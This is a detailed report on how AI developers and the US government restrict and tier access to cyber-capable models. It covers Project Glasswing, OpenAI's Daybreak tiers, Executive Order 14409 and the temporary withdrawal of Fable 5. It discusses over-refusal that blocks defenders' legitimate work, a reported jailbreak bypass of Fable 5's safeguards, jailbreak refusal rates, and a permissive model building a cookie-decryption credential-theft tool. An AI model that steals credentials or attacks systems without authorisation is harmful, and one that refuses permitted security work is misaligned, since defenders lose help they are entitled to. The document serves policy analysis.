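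Security firms could use Mythos Preview to fix flaws in their own products, and Palo Alto Networks shipped over five times its usual number of patches in one release. They could also use the model to better detect attacks on customers, but there is less public evidence of this. The example of detection in Anthropic's May update comes from a bank. Mythos Preview helped it stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

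Open-source software needs a different arrangement because its maintainers are often volunteers who may lack access to the model or the time to use it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and six independent security research firms then checked many of the findings. For each flaw, Anthropic or one of these firms reproduces it and reassesses its severity. If the flaw is real, they check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report for the maintainer. Some maintainers would rather not wait for these checks, so Anthropic sends them unchecked reports on request.

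The outside firms matter because maintainers were already receiving many poor bug reports written by AI. A maintainer who has spent a week on false alarms may ignore the next report, even if it is real. Open-source organizations such as Alpha-Omega also help maintainers sort and process the reports. Even with this help, volunteer maintainers have limited time.

### From 50 partners to 200

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. The new group included suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the first group had mostly lacked. Many were vendors whose code other organisations and governments rely on. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also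 had access.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose partners based on the damage an attack on their code could do. Anthropic estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That figure was not a threshold for entry, but it shows what sort of organisation Anthropic was looking for. A regional hospital would probably not qualify, though it might benefit if the maker of its record system did. Every new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, since a careless partner could let an attacker get hold of the model.

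The same post estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. Even 200 partners are a tiny fraction of that, so Anthropic had begun to offer other things to defenders outside the programme:

- **The Cyber Verification Program.** It opened by May to security professionals whose legitimate work the normal safeguards would block. They could use Opus and Sonnet models with some of those safeguards removed, but not Mythos Preview.
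- **Scanning tools.** Anthropic released, on request, the software that it and its partners had built around the model. One tool maps a codebase, starts several AI agents to search it, sorts their findings and writes reports. Another identifies the parts that an attacker would probably target. Cisco separately published the specification of its own evaluation system.
- **Claude Security.** This product scans a company's code and suggests patches. Any customer with an enterprise subscription could use it, at first with ordinary Opus models.

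These offers rest on the idea that public models can already find many flaws, even if they miss the subtlest ones and are worse than Mythos Preview at exploiting them. A company that has never scanned its code can start with an ordinary model and a good tool without waiting for admission to Project Glasswing, and it may gain more from them than a well-defended company gains from Mythos Preview.

### One model under two names

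On 2 June Anthropic still wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release a model of this class. A week later it released one, Fable 5, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) drew attention to how quickly the company had made this shift.

One reason is probably that Anthropic settled for a less precise safeguard. It had said that safeguards needed to be strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough not to get in defenders' way. Fable 5's safeguards heavily favoured strength. They had the older Opus 4.8 answer some requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and some that looked like attempts to train another model on Claude's answers. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) still described the safeguards on its public models as conservative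 and said that they block most cyber work.

According to Tech Jack Solutions, Anthropic said that Fable 5 handed a request to the older model in under 5% of sessions. That figure includes sessions where the classifier wrongly flagged a harmless request as dangerous. It is a poor measure of what defenders experienced, because most people use Claude for something other than security and would rarely trigger the classifier.

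Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that vetted partners who already had Mythos Preview received Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the new model. Mythos 5 and the public version, Fable 5, both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. That was 60% less than Mythos Preview, so a partner without credits could scan 2.5 times as much code for the same money.

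The split changed the partners' advantage. In April, they had a model that nobody else could use. From June, the public could use an equally capable model for most purposes, except during the weeks when a US government order interrupted access. The partners' advantage was then permission to use the model for hacking.

### Giving out results instead of the model

In August Anthropic found a way to offer Mythos 5's capabilities to many more defenders without giving them direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest danger, because a malicious user can keep steering a model towards something harmful. A user who receives only patches or security alerts has much less opportunity to do this.

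Claude Security therefore began using Mythos 5 for its scans. An enterprise customer picks a codebase, and the product lists each flaw it finds with its type, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix. A person has to approve each fix. The customer can't ask Mythos 5 for an exploit. Anthropic also began working with security companies to use the model in their own products in the same way.

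This is a sensible compromise, but a detailed description of a flaw is also useful to an attacker. Anthropic says the product is for code that the customer owns, so the arrangement is only as safe as the checks on ownership. Ownership is harder to check for open-source code, because anyone can copy it and present it as their own.

Anthropic also set up a $35 million fund for organisations that help open-source maintainers. The fund is nearly nine times the size of the original donations, but it is paid in credits, which can't be used for maintainers' salaries.

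### The three tiers since October

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program into one scheme with three tiers. All three include the current Mythos model (Mythos 5.1 at the time) and the newest Opus and Sonnet models. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes who can apply for each tier, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* describes the identity checks.

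| Tier | Permitted work | Who can get it | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Proof of identity; an answer within days |
| Red Team Access | Also authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks | Internal and government red teams, testing firms; no individuals | Company verification and phishing-resistant sign-in; may take weeks |
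| Specialized Access | Also tests of systems such as power grids and flight controls | A small group of authorised organisations | Review together with the US government |

Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access and did not need new approval for models they already used.

To test how much the tiers restrict Opus 5.5, Anthropic gave the model five attempts at each of ten challenges that involve planning and carrying out a multi-stage attack. Without programme membership, the safeguards blocked the first prompt in all 50 attempts. Under Defense Access they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34 (68%). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on the same benchmark with no safeguards.

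For this kind of attack, Red Team Access removes almost all of the technical protection, so safety depends on whether Anthropic has admitted the right people. Anthropic can also check for misuse afterwards, because users of Mythos models must by default let it keep their data for 30 days. Some organisations can't accept this, because the data may include details of unpatched flaws in their own systems. Anthropic has exempted some customers and is building a version that keeps the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure while automated monitoring continues.

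Two days after the merger, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. Anthropic started a programme that sends models and engineers to the defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks. It also began offering open-source projects regular free scans.

Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, still only for vetted organisations, at $8 and $40 per million tokens. UK AISI, which could not test Mythos 5.1 before release, was among the outside testers this time, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The public version, Fable 5.2, blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early use. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, most of the difference would be harmless requests that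 Fable 5.1 had blocked by mistake.

Mythos models stand out less from Anthropic's other models than they did in April. Opus 5.5 is generally available, and with its safeguards off it outscored Mythos 5.1 on both cybersecurity benchmarks that Anthropic lists. Mythos 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by less than nine points on each. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) points to a footnote in which Anthropic calls the two roughly equal on its other evaluations. Anthropic now mainly limits who can use its models without safeguards.

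### Was withholding the model also marketing?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed the restricted rollout as "fear-based marketing", according to *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber to Vetted Defenders* (2026) in Machine Herald, a news site with AI-written articles. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, but others also suspected a publicity stunt. The charge looks weaker because OpenAI limited its own cybersecurity model to vetted defenders a month after Anthropic's announcement.

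Anthropic got publicity. In March it accidentally exposed a draft blog post that called the model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Shares in seven security companies then fell by 5% to 11% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). By the time of the June expansion, Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion and had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic boosts Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in 15 countries*. A reputation for having the most powerful model may have helped. But Anthropic gave up about nine weeks of sales to ordinary customers and gave away credits, which presumably cost it less than their list price.

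Independent tests show that the danger was not invented, though they can't reveal a motive. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over its simulated company network. Anthropic reported that XBOW, a security testing company, called the model a "significant step up over all existing models" on its test of web exploits. However, outside testers whose results appear in the system card found that the model could not discover a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also took over the UK AISI network, so any large lead Mythos Preview had over all other models was brief.

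In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator thezvi defends the decision by contrasting it with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. He writes that OpenAI held GPT-2 back because it didn't know what the model might do, whereas Anthropic already had exploits in hand, and a public release would have meant selling the means to make more to anyone with a credit card. This argument seems right for April. If the model could do what UK AISI and the software makers saw it do, releasing it without adequate safeguards would have been reckless, even if Anthropic also stood to gain from holding it back.

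A more lasting objection concerns who decides which companies get access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that security companies, which used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models, and that AI companies help decide who gets it. In April, Anthropic named as launch partners two of the seven security companies whose shares had fallen in March, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic suggested in its announcement that an independent body might eventually be a better home for such work, but six months later it was still deciding who got in, jointly with the US government for the top tier.

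## How do OpenAI and Google vary access according to who the user is?

While Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, OpenAI was giving security workers extra permissions on models that anyone could use. It had started this programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026, two months before Project Glasswing. At the same time, it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. "High" is one level below "Critical" in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for dangerous capabilities.

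OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code. The person may want to fix the code or to attack a system that runs it, but the request is the same either way, so a filter can't distinguish the two. A filter strict enough to stop the attacker also stops the defender, so OpenAI designed the programme to check who is asking.

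Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, while a limited set of organisations could get more permissive models by invitation. OpenAI still prohibited verified users from stealing data, creating or spreading malware, or testing systems without permission. It also committed $10 million in credits for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

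### The first cyber model

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 further trained to refuse fewer security requests. The model could also help analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes a plan to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. Only members in the highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, starting with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

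US government agencies did not have access at first. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still discussing it with them. By the end of April, OpenAI planned to offer the next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to government bodies, infrastructure operators, security vendors, cloud platforms and financial institutions, according to Dataconomy (2026).

OpenAI has agreed to keep no data from some business customers. It warned that it might limit these customers' use of the permissive models, because it can't see how they use them and so has little means of spotting misuse. It had the same worry about customers who reach its models through another company's platform, where it may not know who the user is. It has since become more comfortable with such platforms. *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) announced in August that approved defenders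 could use OpenAI's cyber models through Amazon's cloud service.

### One request at different levels

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April. On 7 May it began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure. This brought the number of access levels to three.

| Level | Who gets it | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Any customer | General use, including ordinary programming |
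| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Verified defenders | Reviewing code, assessing vulnerabilities, analysing malware, writing rules to detect attacks, checking patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group, after stronger verification | Authorised penetration tests, simulated attacks, confirming that a flaw is exploitable |

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels of access with a publicly known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. A user asks for a working demonstration of an exploit, which a defender might need to check that a patch works. Ordinary GPT-5.5 either flags the chat or declines to write the exploit, and offers safer help, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions. GPT-5.5 with trusted access writes the exploit, builds a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, and documents both.

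The user then asks to test the exploit on a live internet address. Even with trusted access, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers to help check systems that the user's organisation owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool for the job and uses it to break into a test server.

The live test takes little extra skill because the exploit already exists, but the target is different. It is harmless to attack one's own test server but usually a crime to attack a stranger's, and a model can't tell from an address who owns the machine. OpenAI therefore has to verify the user and agree on permitted uses in advance, then watch for misuse. If it approves the wrong person, the model may well attack a server that person has no right to test.

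### Fewer refusals or more time

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Its users were therefore allowed to do more with abilities that were already on sale to everyone. Withholding a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, instead gives defenders time when attackers can't use it at all.

That head start ends when attackers get a comparable model. Extra permission gives defenders an advantage for as long as the public model's safeguards hold, which could be years or hours. An attacker who finds a good enough jailbreak for GPT-5.5 gets roughly what a verified defender has, but an attacker can't jailbreak a model they can't reach. However, withholding a model also keeps it from every defender outside the chosen group. OpenAI instead gave all defenders the ordinary version at once and let them apply for extra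 permission.

In May, OpenAI and Anthropic were treating models of similar strength differently. A person familiar with GPT-5.5-Cyber told Axios that it was roughly on par with Mythos Preview (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026), although Mythos Preview did somewhat better in UK AISI's tests. A gap that small can't fully explain why OpenAI sold its model to the public and Anthropic didn't. The companies also disagreed about safeguards. OpenAI wrote in April that its safeguards reduced cyber risk enough for the broad release of current models, and it expected versions of them to be enough for more powerful models coming soon. Anthropic did not yet consider any developer's safeguards strong enough.

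### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

By June, OpenAI was calling its work with defenders Daybreak. OpenAI's *Daybreak* describes a combination of models, the coding agent Codex, and Codex Security, a tool that investigates flaws and helps fix them.

On 22 June OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that the new version was more permissive and more capable. It reproduced 85.6% of the known vulnerabilities in the CyberGym benchmark, compared with 81.8% for the preview. According to CyberMaterial, only about 30 partners could use it at first. Anthropic had expanded Project Glasswing to about 200 organisations earlier that month, so OpenAI had the smaller group at the top tier, although it had argued for broad access.

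Many defenders complained that the leading models refused too much of their work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). On 10 August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber. The tiers correspond to two layers of safeguards on the public model, GPT-5.6 Sol: the classifiers and the model's trained refusals. Blue removes the classifiers, while Red provides models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less, including GPT-5.6-Cyber.

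OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version responded to advanced requests, such as linking several exploits together or getting round a login:

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference in this test, presumably because the model's own training leads it to refuse these requests even without the classifiers. The test leaves out the everyday defensive work that OpenAI recommends Blue for, so it doesn't measure what most users gain. It does show why a penetration tester might find Blue inadequate.

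The percentages also measure willingness rather than skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into exploits on one benchmark, but on a harder benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue did best within the standard step limit. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter, less detailed reports, so a team that mostly reviews code may lose nothing by staying with Blue.

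One of OpenAI's examples shows how much Red permits. A user asked for a tool that bypasses the password-store prompts on a Mac and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser, which can keep a person logged in to websites. Of the four versions, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. In May, OpenAI had said that trusted access did not allow credential theft. A tester with a client's permission may need to demonstrate that such theft is possible, but criminals want the same tool, so safety at this level depends heavily on vetting.

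### What members have to accept

Approved individuals and organisations can join either tier. OpenAI checks their identity, restricts what they may use the models for, monitors them, and requires legal declarations about their work. It also guards against account theft, since a thief would get the member's permissions. From June, individuals with access to the most permissive models had to use stronger account security, while organisations could instead confirm that their own sign-in system resisted phishing. From 1 September, every individual account in Daybreak needed a hardware security key, a physical device used to sign in.

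Even an honest member can cause harm if an AI agent goes beyond its instructions. OpenAI advises members to run agents in isolated environments, specify which systems the agents may access, and have an automated reviewer check risky actions before the agent takes them. It "strongly encourages" Codex customers to use this review but does not require it. Much therefore depends on each customer's care, and a mistake would matter most with the models that refuse the fewest requests.

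Defenders can also benefit without joining OpenAI's access program, because OpenAI lets companies such as Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks build the models into security products and services for their customers. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were also launch partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, so some of the largest security companies have had early access from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

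OpenAI has also given access to public bodies abroad. Its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month, which suggests regular, large-scale work, although a token count doesn't measure how much of that work was useful.

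For organisations that can't afford this, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion commitment in September to protect essential services through subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships. Anthropic promised a tenth as much in credits for Project Glasswing in April, but the sums aren't directly comparable because OpenAI's includes services as well as access. Training may be worth more than credits to a small water company that has nobody to run the model.

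### GPT-6 Astra and the return of withholding

Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach this level. In expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

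OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. It reserved the most advanced cybersecurity work for testers, whom Fortune (2026) describes as "a handful of partners", and planned to extend it to Daybreak Blue later. The ordinary release began on 3 September with a limited set of Daybreak organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days". A few days is too short for most patches, so the limit on who could use the model's hacking skills mattered more than the head start.

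That limit depends on the public version refusing to help attackers. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the tests leave out the classifiers that also protect the public version and use prompts designed to defeat earlier models. The comparison therefore makes GPT-5.6 Sol look weaker than it was in ordinary use. Still, an attacker can try again after a refusal, so even GPT-6 Astra needs the classifiers.

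OpenAI also began to restrict access for accounts it considers higher-risk. GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of requests from these accounts, and monitoring uses more of the user's history. This seems sensible, since it puts some of the burden of safeguards on suspicious users and leaves other customers alone. But OpenAI could wrongly flag and restrict legitimate researchers, because security research can look a lot like an attack.

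OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced another specialised model on 5 November. It went first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which draws on reports by CyberScoop and TechCrunch. OpenAI says the model outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cybersecurity tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. If this is right, Red customers now have a model that is stronger as well as more permissive, which gives them a head start like the one Glasswing's partners had. In return, OpenAI added more identity and account checks, and the model reports back to the company more often during high-risk work.

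A week later, OpenAI added two narrower products, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026). Daybreak Red Team, which is different from the Red tier, uses agents to look for weaknesses in a customer's web application and to confirm that a patch blocks the exploit. OpenAI limits which applications the agents can reach. Defense Factory investigates reported flaws and prepares fixes for engineers to review. Like Anthropic's Claude Security, both products direct the model towards a fixed task.

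### Google's versions

Google also introduced a specialised model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, in September 2026 alongside the ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iClarified's *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*. On 30 September it announced Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model, and restricted access at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Restricting early access gives everyone time to prepare only if the first users include people who can fix widely used software. Otherwise it mainly gives the developer time to improve its safeguards.

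### Broad access or a small group?

OpenAI calls its approach "democratized access". A company representative told reporters in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI believes developers should set objective criteria, such as proof of identity, and automate the checks over time, so that small organisations can qualify on the same terms as large ones.

The best argument for this is that, even by Anthropic's estimate, far more defenders need the most advanced tools than any company can pick by hand. Many do work that a software maker can't do for them, such as finding out which of a hospital's machines lack a patch or whether an intruder is already inside. Attackers don't have to apply for access to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers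 who use these models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI already expected in February that many capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available.

The case for a small group rests on what identity checks can't establish. They confirm who someone is, but an honest person can change employer, lose an account to a thief, or misjudge what an agent will do. Suppose that each member has a probability *q* of causing a serious incident in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one incident among *n* members is

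1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If *q* is 0.1%, the chance is about 5% with 50 members and over 99% with 5,000. That value of *q* is only an illustration, but OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. A small group of major software makers can produce much of the benefit, and the 5,000th member will rarely be able to protect as many people as one of those companies can.

The harm a member can do by misusing a model depends on what they can get from it. A member who misuses a public model with slightly fewer refusals may gain little over a criminal using a free one, but misuse of the strongest exploit-building model available could do great damage. An analyst named Jain, quoted on longform.social, attributes Anthropic's tighter restrictions partly to Mythos's stronger offensive abilities, though this reason became weaker after GPT-5.5 came out.

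Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is neutral about how many customers should get access. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, and admitting more customers increases that revenue. Anthropic admitted only a small group, which led to suspicion that scarcity was good marketing. Each company's principles suit its business, though its arguments may still be sound.

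Their programmes have also become more alike. OpenAI keeps its strongest cyber models for a small group, and since October Anthropic has let independent researchers apply for its lowest tier. The programmes still differ in how they treat individuals who want to carry out simulated attacks. OpenAI can approve them for Daybreak Red, whereas Anthropic's Red Team Access is only for organisations. Organisations are easier to verify and have more to lose, but this restriction excludes independent researchers who may be just as skilled.

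Records of misuse would be the most useful evidence for deciding how broad access should be. If thousands of verified users went a year without a serious incident, and outside auditors could confirm it, the case for broad access would be much stronger. A major intrusion through a verified account would weigh heavily against it, especially if the attacker could not have done it with a public model. It also matters whose work leads to fixes. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in MikroTik's router software, and MikroTik released fixes. A programme open only to software makers would have missed these flaws unless MikroTik had joined and found them itself. But this is only one case, and a small programme could admit national agencies. The evidence for broad access would be stronger if important fixes regularly came from small teams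 that no selection committee would have thought to invite.

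## What part does the US government play in release and access?

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use their strongest models and when. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave federal agencies a role in both decisions. The order told the agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for developers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that political infighting over how strict and mandatory the scheme should be had delayed the order for weeks.

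### The terms of the order

The order's full text appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under Section 3, which covers new models, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The director bases the decision on a classified benchmark, a set of tests of a model's hacking skills. The order did not set a threshold but gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to choose one. Because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme.

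The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework together with developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- choose those partners together with the government.

The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner and gets the model first. It has up to 30 days with the model before the next partners get it, and they may get it weeks before the public does. Some reports, such as JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, wrongly place the 30 days before public release. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026),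 an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

Section 2 is mostly about existing systems and their flaws. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. AI companies and infrastructure operators can choose to take part. The clearinghouse is to coordinate searches for vulnerabilities so that teams don't interfere with each other, confirm the findings, and help distribute patches in order of priority. CISA must also make security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, easier to get for organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

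Anthropic reported a bottleneck in checking and patching flaws during Project Glasswing, and a clearinghouse could relieve it. But that takes staff, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order provided no new money, so agencies have to rely on existing budgets. It adds that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for the 2027 fiscal year. It also warns that attackers may target the federal systems involved because they hold so much sensitive information about models and threats.

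The final clause of section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The clause limits only what agencies can do under section 3. It doesn't change their powers under other laws, such as export controls. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not use the clause to sue the government.

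### A model's path through the process

Suppose a developer has a powerful new model in early 2027 and takes part in every step. The dates below are invented, but the sequence and the 30-day limit come from the order.

| 2027 | Step | Time limit in the order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer asks whether the model is covered | None |
| 8 March | The NSA decides that it is | None |
| 10 March | Government testers get access | At most 30 days |
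| 9 April | Jointly chosen partners get access | None |
| 9 May | The developer releases the model to the public | None |

The partners in this example have the model for 30 days before the public does, but only because the developer chose to wait that long. Under the order, the developer could have released the model to everyone on 10 April, when the partners had barely started.

The government's turn can also cost the partners time. Let *D*₀ be the date when they could otherwise have started and *g* the number of days they wait for the government. Their head start is then

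*H* = *A* − (*D*₀ + *g*),

where *A* is still the date when attackers can get a comparable capability. If the developer is well ahead of its competitors and postpones its own general release by *g* days, *A* moves too and *H* stays the same. But if attackers get a comparable model from someone else, each day of government testing comes out of the partners' time. If such a model appeared on 24 April, the partners would have 15 days, instead of the 45 they would have had from 10 March. Under the May draft, a full 90-day review would have kept them waiting until 8 June, 45 days after the attackers.

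Shortening the maximum from 90 days to 30 was therefore good for defenders outside government, if 30 days is enough to test a model properly. UK AISI's three tiers of testing would take a little over a month in total. The government could make up for the delay by using its early access to find flaws in widely used software and report them to the makers through the clearinghouse.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

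The government first intervened in a release before the framework existed. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order and three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

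The bypass that Amazon researchers had found in Fable 5's safeguards prompted the directive. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about it that same Friday, according to PBS. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. It argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release anything new. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

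Officials had reason to act quickly, because Fable 5 was already on sale and they could hardly establish in an afternoon how far the bypass went. But an export control was a poor fit for the danger, since a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Mythos 5 didn't depend on the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed, because only vetted partners could use it, and they already had permission to look for vulnerabilities. The government had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards for weeks before the launch, so a developer can evidently cooperate with pre-deployment testing and still lose its model in the first week.

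The directive also affected Anthropic's customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a company might count as exporting the model if a foreign employee used it, even indirectly through an internal tool that passed requests to it. At least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to express concern, according to The National's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026).

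On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, which Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes as big companies and agencies. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. Fable 5's customers had been without it for almost three weeks, and the organisations that regained Mythos 5 first had been without it for two weeks. In the meantime, they could use Anthropic's older models, presumably including Mythos Preview for Glasswing partners.

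By then Anthropic had added the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. Besides the help for evaluators, it also promised the government that it would tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, show them its reports on attackers before publication, and take part in the clearinghouse. Anthropic presents these as its own commitments, partly continuing earlier work. But they came on the day the controls ended, so it is hard to know how freely the company made them.

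### The request to limit GPT-5.6

In June, before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, the national cyber director's office and the White House's science and technology office asked the company to release the model only to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. A source said officials made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards. Altman had discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June, and Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it.

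OpenAI agreed, and the limited preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told employees the government was approving access one customer at a time. OpenAI's executives could not explain how the approvals worked. They told reporters that the company sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and said it did not want future releases to work this way.

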